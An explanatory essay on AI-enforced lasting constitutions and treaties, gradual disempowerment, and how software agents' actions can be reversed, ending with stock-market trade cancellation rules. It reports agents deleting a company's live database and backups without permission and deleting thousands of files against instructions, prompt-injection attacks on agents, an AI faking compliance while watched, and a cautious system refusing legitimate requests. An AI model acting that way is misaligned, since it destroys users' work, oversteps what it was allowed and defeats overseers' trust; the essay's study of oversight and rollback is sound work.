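The AI also needs the power to enforce the constitution. It could run the country itself, or every military and police machine could obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AI and stop anyone from building disloyal machines. In the extreme case, a separate AI would watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two more decades at that rate would cut the cost to about $2,400 a year.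 Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, raise a rival power or escape into space.

The dominant power then stores copies of the AI in several places. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the surviving sites rebuild any lost site by the end of that year. Five sites would all be destroyed in the same year about once in ten billion years. That figure assumes that the sites fail independently, but a world war or a computer virus could destroy several at once.

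Finally, the dominant power checks newer AIs against the original. An AI that does real work has to keep learning, and what it learns might shift its goals. So the dominant power can reload an untouched copy of the original, brief it and ask whether its successors still serve the constitution. It can also put decisions to a vote among several copies. If three copies each go wrong independently 5 per cent of the time, a majority goes wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't correct a flaw that all the copies share.

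Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storing information and defending against disruption, but less sure about alignment and drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They say much less about whether anyone would do this than about whether it is feasible. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up new technology and economic growth altogether.

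### Turning ten secure years into twenty

A government's hold on power could become irreversible long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Leaders who double the length of each stage must also make each one safer than the last to have a good chance of keeping power indefinitely. If the risk of losing power stays at 10 per cent per stage, they have less than an even chance of completing seven stages, or 1,270 years, and will certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on AI improving rulers' security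 faster than new dangers arise.

He suggests the process may already have begun. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States builds the most powerful AI first and bases lasting institutions on the same ideas, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, the variance is 2,500. If this century's events shift the odds to 79 to 21, in either direction, the variance falls to about 1,660. A well-informed observer in 2100 could therefore still predict the wrong outcome about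 one time in five. The estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. It also depends on how soon AI transforms the world. He puts the chance that an explosive acceleration of AI progress begins within ten years at over one in three in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*.

### Treaties that the weapons themselves obey

Two countries could use the same method without either ruling the other. Each would build its military and police AIs to obey a shared treaty and verify that the other had done the same. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes a version of this in which agents carry out their government's instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. Without such a limit, an agent may break a treaty because it calculates that its government would benefit. Other governments cannot tell whether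 anyone ordered the breach and may assume that someone did.

Suppose two neighbouring countries agree that no armed drone may cross their border, and they build the rule into every drone's software. If a general orders an attack across the border, the drones will not carry it out. The other country no longer has to trust the general, but it must be sure that the drones run the software it inspected. If one side secretly alters 100 of its 10,000 drones and inspectors examine 200 at random, they have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. They would not find any altered drones kept in an undeclared warehouse, and a later software update could make the inspection results invalid. MacAskill thinks better tools for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings could make verification possible in principle. Inspectors would still need access to every relevant machine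 to use such tools.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes an agreement that avoids this difficulty by not relying on AI enforcers. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training, and inspectors would track AI chips and verify what they are used for. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to check than an AI's goals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

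AI enforcement is most clearly attractive when one side expects to become much stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who don't believe this might attack first. One obstacle is that a penalty large enough to deter a country today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Another is that intentions change, so one president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next will do. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is difficult if American dominance is certain. It is more feasible if rivals doubt that dominance is coming, or expect it to be temporary, because they then need only enough reassurance not to start a war.

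An enforcing AI could solve both problems if both sides installed it before the balance of power shifted, which is a reason to agree early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of complete dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000. Once either side's chance of winning rises above about 92 per cent, it would rather gamble than agree to an even split.

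The usual advice to wait and learn more fails here, because the two sides would agree to the deal only while neither knows who will win. But an early deal would rely on largely untested enforcement methods, and the stronger side would later have a strong incentive to look for a way out. The same methods could also make threats irrevocable, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so they could commit a state to automated nuclear retaliation as easily as to a peace treaty.

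### Losing control without a decision

People write constitutions and treaties deliberately, and can refuse to sign them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could instead lose control of their institutions without anybody choosing that outcome. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and decide what to buy, and, less visibly, because these institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence limits even dictators, because their guards can refuse to fire.

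AI could weaken that dependence. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops those payments for a month costs it 5 per cent of its annual revenue. If AI replaces most workers and the government taxes AI companies instead, wages might supply only 6 per cent of its revenue, and the same strike would cost it 0.5 per cent. People could still vote, but officials would lose less by ignoring them between elections. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But its citizens still work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs them to.

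Attempts to protect people in one area can leave them weaker in another. If the state pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, it prevents poverty but gains economic power over them. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it. Aligning each AI with its owner's instructions wouldn't solve this, because a tax office's software can do what officials ask while the government comes to need the public less.

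Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People act on what they expect to happen, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money. Those who expect to lose their influence may organise well before they lose it, and the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the trend. He is probably right that a decline without serious opposition is unlikely, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, people have to resist while employers and governments still need them.

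The two routes could also combine, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would find it easier to adopt a permanent constitution they disliked.

### Where the mechanism could fail

Alignment is the most doubtful step in building an AI that enforces a constitution. Current methods are imperfect, and an AI might follow the text only while someone is watching. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI capable of weighing reasons would treat rules imposed under threat of retraining as outside constraints, pretend to share them, and look for ways around them. This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result, but the possibility matters because the later steps would preserve any flaw in the original AI by storing it in five places and checking its successors against it.

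Finnveden and colleagues would test the AI in simulated crises and examine its internal workings. They concede that testers can't simulate every situation, so an AI might misbehave only in situations it knows the testers could not have produced. They would therefore supervise it closely whenever something unprecedented happens. They also expect that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge, so failing to align the AI would not simply return the world to ordinary politics.

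Even a perfectly loyal AI would have to interpret the text it enforces. Suppose a treaty from 2040 forbids armed forces to enter the other country's territory, and in 2240 one side disables the other's power stations with software. The original AI has to learn two centuries of history before it can rule on this, and what it learns may change how it reads the treaty. The order in which it learns could matter too, as it did for the search agents that Xiao and Yu tested. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and comparing their rulings. If the copies still disagree, a sufficiently cautious regime could avoid the question or ban the research that raised it, which would preserve the constitution but stop progress in philosophy or technology.

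A looser text would be easier to adapt but less binding. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its own models, in which the company warns that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and favours judgement in new circumstances. But judgement also gives a future enforcer more room to depart from what the text's drafters wanted. In the treaty case, the two states' AIs might interpret the text differently in good faith, so the states would need a common court or a rule for settling disputes.

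Another problem is that the trillion-year claim assumes a power that no rival can challenge. One reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection would take over if several long-lived AI institutions competed. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies a related question, using evolutionary game theory to predict which constitutions survive among AI agents that trade and expand. Copying a constitution perfectly doesn't help it if its followers grow more slowly than their rivals. If two groups start equal and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the second will be about 130 times as large after 500 years. MacAskill replies that future technology may make territory much easier to defend than to attack, so that even a slow-growing group could keep what it has. That may be true, but defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, have been temporary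 so far.

Many attempts at permanence have failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's gods with one, but traditional worship gradually returned after his death. Other countries destroyed Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove the causes of such failures, since an AI enforcer need not age and a world government would have no foreign enemies, but they stress that their list of causes is incomplete. An analysis they cite suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age, so removing one cause may achieve little while the others remain. Among outside threats, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single successful attack could do more damage where one system controls everything.

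### What might be worth making permanent

Lasting commitments can still be worth making. Suppose the chance of war between two great powers is 1 per cent a year. Over fifty years, they have about a 40 per cent chance of fighting at least once. If a treaty enforced by AI halved the annual risk, that figure would fall to 22 per cent. If the war could kill hundreds of millions of people, this reduction might justify accepting a treaty that is hard to amend.

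Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from taking hold for good. They favour institutions that resist change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI could prevent coups, for example, while leaving voters free to replace the government. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a similar division for documents that guide AI models. Commitments based on human rights and democracy would stay relatively fixed, and the public would help revise the working rules over time. This keeps the fixed part small, but someone still has to decide whether a new dispute falls under a right or a working rule.

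MacAskill describes an even more limited start in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* ("viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a nearly ideal future). In his scenario, the country leading in AI invites every other country to a one-month constitutional convention. The delegates could adopt a constitution for a single year and renegotiate it with better advice, repeating this for as long as they needed. But delegates who can extend their mandate every year are in much the same position as the rulers who use ten secure years to secure another ten. Whether the arrangement stayed temporary would depend on who commanded the police and armed forces when the year ended, and on whether those forces would obey a vote against renewal.

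## Undoing what a software agent has done

Switching off a software agent prevents further actions but doesn't reverse those it has already taken. In the same way, a vote against renewing a constitution can change what the armed forces do next, but not what they have already done. Suppose the packaging company's manager finds one morning that her agent has spent an hour ordering boxes in the wrong size. It has changed the size in a shared order file, emailed supplier A to ask for 10,000 boxes, paid A a $3,000 deposit and told A that the company could pay up to $1.20 a box. She can stop the agent at once, but she still has to deal with the altered file, the emailed request, the deposit and the disclosure of the company's price limit.

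### Resetting the agent and repairing the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what an agent changes into epistemic state and world state. Epistemic state is the agent's working text: its instructions, the messages it has read and the conclusions it has drawn. World state is everything the agent has changed outside itself. The manager can reset the epistemic state in a second by cutting the working text back to its eight o'clock version. The agent then has no record of the order, but A still has the email, the deposit and the price limit.

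| What the agent did | What the manager can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the box size in the order file | Put back a saved version | Restoration, if nobody has used or edited the file since |
| Emailed A to ask for 10,000 boxes | Send a correction | Compensation, because A has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| Paid a $3,000 deposit | Get a refund, less a $300 fee | Compensation, at a cost of $300 and some days without the money |
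| Revealed the $1.20 limit | Nothing that makes A forget it | Neither |

Zhai and colleagues treat a booking that the customer can cancel for a fee as compensable and a settled payment as irreversible, so the deposit's place in the table depends on whether A is willing to return it. Revealing the price limit could cost the company more than the deposit. If A would have settled for $1.10 and now insists on $1.18, the company pays an extra $9,600 over a year. The manager can limit the damage by buying from supplier B, which hasn't heard the figure, or by giving the agent a lower limit for the next contract.

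Resetting the agent can make things worse. The reset agent would bargain with A as if the limit were still secret, and it might pay the deposit again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, cites research on this problem. After a reset, an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently, so the bank's computer may treat the second payment as a new one. The company needs a record of payments and messages outside the agent's working text, and the agent must check that record before it acts after a reset.

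Zhai and colleagues say that epistemic state can always be rolled back. This is true of the working text of a single session, but many agents also save summaries for later use. If the packaging agent has saved a note that the company buys large boxes from A, deleting the original conversation does not delete the note. Ding and colleagues found that most methods of forgetting edit one copy of a fact while other copies survive in summaries and search indexes.

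*Revisable by Design* mainly argues that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are. A more capable model still can't unsend an email. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the paper is more useful for its practical advice, which is to give agents tools that include a way to cancel and to leave irreversible steps until late in the task.

Zhai and colleagues also offer a method for when users change their minds partway through a task. The software finds the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new instructions, reverses everything from that point on as far as possible, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the method did about as well as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. But it also reverses later actions that the user still wants. If the agent ordered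 the wrong boxes and then booked a lorry that could carry any size, the software would cancel the lorry too. The proof that the method is optimal compares only different rollback points, so it doesn't consider cancelling the boxes alone.

### When an earlier state can be restored exactly

A command called "undo" doesn't guarantee restoration. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

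1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The order file meets all three conditions if the company has a saved version, the manager may overwrite the file, and only her staff have opened it. If a warehouse contractor has already downloaded the file and rearranged the shelves, she can still restore the file exactly, but the third condition fails. The deposit fails the second condition because she can see on her bank statement exactly what the agent paid but has no power to take it back. The email fails the third condition as soon as A receives it.

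Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes. They then assign a class to each of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol:

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Reading the order file | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1 | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 31 (5.8%) |
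| R2 | A further act, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Booking a lorry that the company can cancel for $50 | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to an account | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4 | No act can recall the effect or make up for it | Revealing the price limit | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, 57 per cent are in R4 and 15 per cent in R1. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and an unfamiliar tool goes into R4 by default.

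The two taxonomies classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. A correction would probably fix the email about the box size but would not help with the one about the price limit. A fixed rule for the "send email" tool has to cover both, so the stricter class seems safer, though it treats many harmless emails as irreversible.

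The ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He rated 148 and agreed with the registry on 75 of them, about half. He chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. The biggest gap was in R1, the class for exactly restorable changes. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry rates R1, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools in the whole sample. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change, which depend on the company as well as the tool. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so his review is neither an independent check nor a measure of the registry's accuracy.

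Even closing a browser tab can be fully undone only in some circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab that had contained unsent text in a plain box, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Text in a box with formatting tools didn't come back in any of them.

### What the classes would have caught

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two sets of test tasks and marked each point where their software would have paused for a person's approval. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. These attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the attack to a particular action.

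Their software would have paused before that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, based only on whether a tool reads or writes, would have paused in 18. The extra 11 depend on a session rule. Once an agent has read any data, the software treats every action that could send information out as R4, unless the company has approved the destination. Opening a web page counts as such an action because the address an agent requests can carry stolen data to the site's owner. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18.

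The better coverage added few requests for approval. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Both come to about 1.6 pauses per run, although Waghmare and Sufi had hypothesised that their method would reduce the number of pauses. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a pause.

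A replay also can't show what happens after a pause. The person might approve the harmful action, or the agent might find another route. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they have not shown a reduction in real harm and that all the runs came from one model.

### Restoring a file without losing later work

Suppose the agent mistakenly changes the box size in the order file at nine o'clock, and a colleague adds a new delivery address to the file at ten. At eleven the manager restores the copy saved just before nine, which corrects the box size but also removes the new address.

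Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with small text files, and restoring the old copy erased the later work every time. They also tested two safer procedures. One restores the old copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The other, a three-way merge, compares the old copy, the agent's version and the current file, and undoes only the agent's changes. The merge kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

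Databases have the same problem. If the agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but also deletes the colleague's row. In Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their files, the usual command for undoing the last version removed a colleague's newer version from the history and left the agent's in place. A test of an undo procedure therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives. These experiments made one change at a time, and people who edit a file during the recovery could cause further problems.

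The longer the company waits to restore a shared file, the more work it can lose. If its staff make five changes an hour, restoring a copy from an hour ago loses about five changes, and restoring one from eight hours ago loses about forty.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In late April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, with access to PocketOS's live systems at a cloud provider called Railway. It needed one command and nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The command also erased the backups, because Railway stored them too close to the database, as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. When Crane asked the agent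 for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed and had acted without permission. (A model's account of itself after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action.)

Railway already gave anyone who deleted data through its website 48 hours to reverse the decision, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. But when a program sent the instruction directly to Railway's systems, the deletion took effect at once. Another customer had lost data this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent.

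Crane began to rebuild his records from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. The data probably came from the separate copies Railway keeps off site in case of disaster. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours and lists significant data loss, but leaves out the recovery.

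PocketOS was lucky by Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. A full record existed, but Crane had to rely on Railway to restore it. The rental firms had also been without a working system for more than a day, which no backup could undo. Any bookings they took on paper in the meantime would have had to be added by hand.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whichever route the instruction takes. This makes an agent's mistaken deletion much easier to reverse, provided someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

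Recovery was harder in a case from September 2026, which the developer described in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave his original files alone. The test folder contained links to the originals, and when the agent cleaned up, it followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the older versions that Git had stored on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. Both cases suggest keeping at least one copy where the agent's commands can't reach it.

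### Sagas and compensating transactions

Backups don't help with a cancelled lorry or a half-finished order. Database researchers were working on this kind of problem long before AI agents existed. In an ordinary database transaction, the database makes either all of the changes or none. While it runs, other users may have to wait for the records it is using, which is fine for a transfer that takes milliseconds but not for a task that takes hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Other people's transactions can run between the steps. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

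Suppose the packaging agent reserves warehouse space, orders the boxes and then finds that no lorry is available. It cancels the boxes and then releases the space. The company ends up with no order and no reservation, but it isn't quite back where it started. The supplier may have kept a fee, and the warehouse may have turned another customer away while the space was taken.

The order of the steps affects the cost of undoing them. Suppose cancelling the boxes costs $500, cancelling a lorry costs $20, and the boxes and the lorry each have a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. If the agent orders the boxes first, it has to cancel them in 9 per cent of attempts, at an average cost of $45 per attempt. If it books the lorry first, the average is $1.80. The step that is hardest to reverse should therefore come last where possible.

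*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to groups of AI agents. It pairs each operation with a compensating one and keeps the details needed to carry it out, since language models can lose track of them in a long task. One weakness, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *POLAR*, is that a language model writes the compensating steps. Ding and colleagues add that the approach assumes a compensating step exists, but there is none for a disclosed price limit.

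Another system, STRATUS, repairs faults in cloud computing services. It keeps a list of its actions, and if a repair fails, it reverses them to return the service to a safe state. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on such services, reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Reversal is easier here than in purchasing because an operator usually doesn't need anyone else's consent to restart its own server.

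Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way back before the agent acts. People first write a list of which tools reverse which others. Whenever the agent is about to change something, the software searches the list for steps that would undo the change and scores each step between 0 and 1:

exact reversal: w

compensation: w × (1 − loss)

irreversible action: 0

Here w is the list writer's confidence in the entry, and loss is the share of value that the writer expects compensation not to recover. A sequence's score is that of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. If w is 0.95, POLAR allows an order that loses 10% of its value on cancellation, which scores 0.855, but blocks one that loses 30%, which scores 0.665.

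Scoring a sequence by its weakest step makes the reason for a refusal easy to find, but it ignores the sequence's length. A sequence of ten steps that each score 0.85 also scores 0.85. If the scores were independent chances of success, which Kang and colleagues don't claim, all ten steps would succeed only about one time in five.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower than before. On the shop's tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with POLAR and to 0.211 with a simplified version of SagaLLM's method. This may be because customers often want things that are hard to reverse, so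 a cautious system refuses legitimate requests. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't count the harmful actions POLAR prevented.

Systems like these remain rare in research. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 describe any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that restore only an agent's own memory or a half-finished task, so methods for reversing an outside effect such as a payment are rarer still. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs. The survey covers research on agents with lasting memory, so it would miss the refund procedures that banks and shops already use. Interest is growing, however. None of the works from before 2025 deals with rollback, compared with 9.5 per cent of those from 2026.

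### Rollbacks that involve other companies

The packaging company can install its own backups, but it can't reverse an order without the supplier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for this, called rollback infrastructure. They would include the means to void or undo an agent's actions and a standard way for people to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies already take down posts. If agents come to handle far more transactions, these companies would have to process many more requests, and other industries would need to build similar services from scratch.

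Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to help people make deals as well as undo them. For example, two companies could let their agents trade on condition that an independent party reverses the deal if one agent tricked the other into breaking its rules. A company might then deal with an agent it would otherwise avoid. In the negotiation competition described earlier, one entry used hidden commands to make opponents reveal their limits. A rollback could have voided the resulting deals, but it could not have made the limits secret again.

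One difficulty is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. Suppose a wrong order does $300 of damage, and checking each order costs the company $5 but cuts the rate of wrong orders from 5 per cent to 2. If the company bears the damage, each $5 check saves it $9 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If it can void wrong orders free of charge, it has no reason to check. The average damage then rises from $6 per order to $15, and the supplier or the rollback service pays for it. Developers would also have less reason to build tools for supervising their agents.

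Chan and colleagues suggest using insurance terms to deal with this. If the company must pay the first $200 of any loss, checking saves it $6 per order, so it will spend the $5. A flat premium wouldn't encourage checking, because the company would pay it either way. Basing the premium on the agent's record of errors might. Chan and colleagues also ask whether to limit rollbacks to agents that are reliable enough.

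The other main difficulty is uncertainty for the businesses whose deals are undone. A supplier that regularly loses 2 per cent of its orders to rollbacks can allow for that when it buys materials. If the share swings between 1 and 20 per cent from week to week, it has to hold spare stock or risk running out, and either way its prices will probably rise. Chan and colleagues think governments could require rollbacks where the benefits outweigh such costs, as American law already does by letting customers dispute fraudulent card payments.

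They leave open how people might abuse a rollback system. For example, a company could place an order, keep looking for a better price, and blame the agent when it finds one. The supplier could then treat every order as provisional, and the company would lose the benefit of being able to commit itself.

A deadline would limit both the abuse and the uncertainty, but it has to suit both sides. If an agent signs a contract at two in the morning, the manager may not read it until nine, so a one-hour right to cancel would be useless. A seven-hour right would do little harm to a supplier whose factory opens at nine, but a supplier whose factory runs through the night would have to either delay the order or risk cutting 10,000 boxes that nobody will pay for.

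## Cancelling trades, payments and contracts made by machines

Stock markets also limit how long a trade can be cancelled, generally to far less than seven hours. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, lets a senior officer void certain "clearly erroneous" trades that brokers make outside the exchanges. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. In extraordinary circumstances the officer can act later, but usually no later than the start of trading the next day. Shares change hands so often that by then several other people may have acted on the mistaken trade.

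### The 60 per cent line on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, American share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered. Some orders were filled at "stub quotes", prices such as a cent or $100,000 that dealers had posted to meet a duty to quote, not expecting anyone to trade at them. More than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

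After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. If a share stood at $40 before the crash, someone who sold it at $16 got it back, but someone who sold at $16.40 was one percentage point short of the threshold and lost $23.60 a share.

The rules then in force allowed cancellation at a gap of only 10 per cent when five or more stocks were involved, but they also let the exchanges pick a higher figure, which traders could not know in advance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, criticised this process in its order approving new rules, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010).

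Cancelling a trade also harms people who made no mistake. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 of these shares at $15 during the crash and sells them at $35 a few minutes later, for a gain of $20,000. The exchange then cancels her purchase but not her sale. She now owes 1,000 shares, and she loses $5,000 if she buys them at $40. Four of those who wrote to the SEC wanted the exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. If the exchange had repriced her purchase to $36, she would have lost $1,000, but she would not have ended the day owing shares without knowing it.

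Fear of cancellation can also make a crash worse. Market participants told investigators that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled affected their willingness to keep trading, according to an extract from the regulators' report reposted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). A trader who expects her bargains to be cancelled while her bad purchases stand has good reason to stop buying when buyers are most needed.

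The new rules of September 2010 removed most of the exchanges' discretion. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, and no automatic pause in trading applied, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price. For 5 to 19 stocks, the figure was 10 per cent. A weakness of fixed thresholds, as one commenter pointed out to the SEC, is that a trader could move an event from the 10 per cent category into the 30 per cent one by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock.

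### Why Knight Capital had to keep its trades

Less than two years later, a different kind of mistake tested the rules. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly and reactivated an old, defective function in the program that sent its orders to the market. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders when it had only 212 to fill, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares, according to SEC (2013). The firm lost more than $460 million.

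The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, as City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports. One affected company was Wizzard Software, whose shares had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. Knight wanted to cancel many more trades, but the SEC held to its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012).

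A price threshold catches trades at absurd prices, but most of Knight's unwanted trades were at plausible prices. Knight lost about $1.16 for each share traded, or 3 per cent of a $40 share, though this is only a rough guide because part of the loss came from getting rid of the shares afterwards. A price threshold would also miss a purchasing agent that orders the same boxes 50 times at the correct price.

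The 2010 rules also said that a system failure could justify cancellation only if the system belonged to an exchange. There is a good argument for that limit. Knight was best placed to prevent the error, and its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. The people who sold shares to Knight could not have known that it was buying by mistake, and many would have reinvested the money within minutes. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty. That certainty came at the expense of Knight's shareholders, who lost 70 per cent of their equity, as Financial Planning's *Schapiro* records.

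Since then the rules have moved further towards letting trades stand. Exchanges now keep trading within moving price bands, which prevent most trades at absurd prices. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), a trade inside the bands during normal hours is final, with a few exceptions. FINRA will cancel an off-exchange trade because of a broker's own technical fault only if the trade fell outside the bands and the broker certifies that the fault was genuine.

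Finality can also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. On 3 June 2024, a software update at the New York Stock Exchange made shares in Berkshire Hathaway appear to plunge. Customers of the broker Interactive Brokers rushed to buy, and some of their orders went through at much higher prices (Bloomberg Tax, *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch*, 2024). The exchange refused to cancel those trades (Kirui, *Interactive Brokers Faces $48M Loss Following NYSE Trading Error*, 2024). Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers, claimed compensation from the exchange and received none (Interactive Brokers, 2024).

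### What the programmer knew

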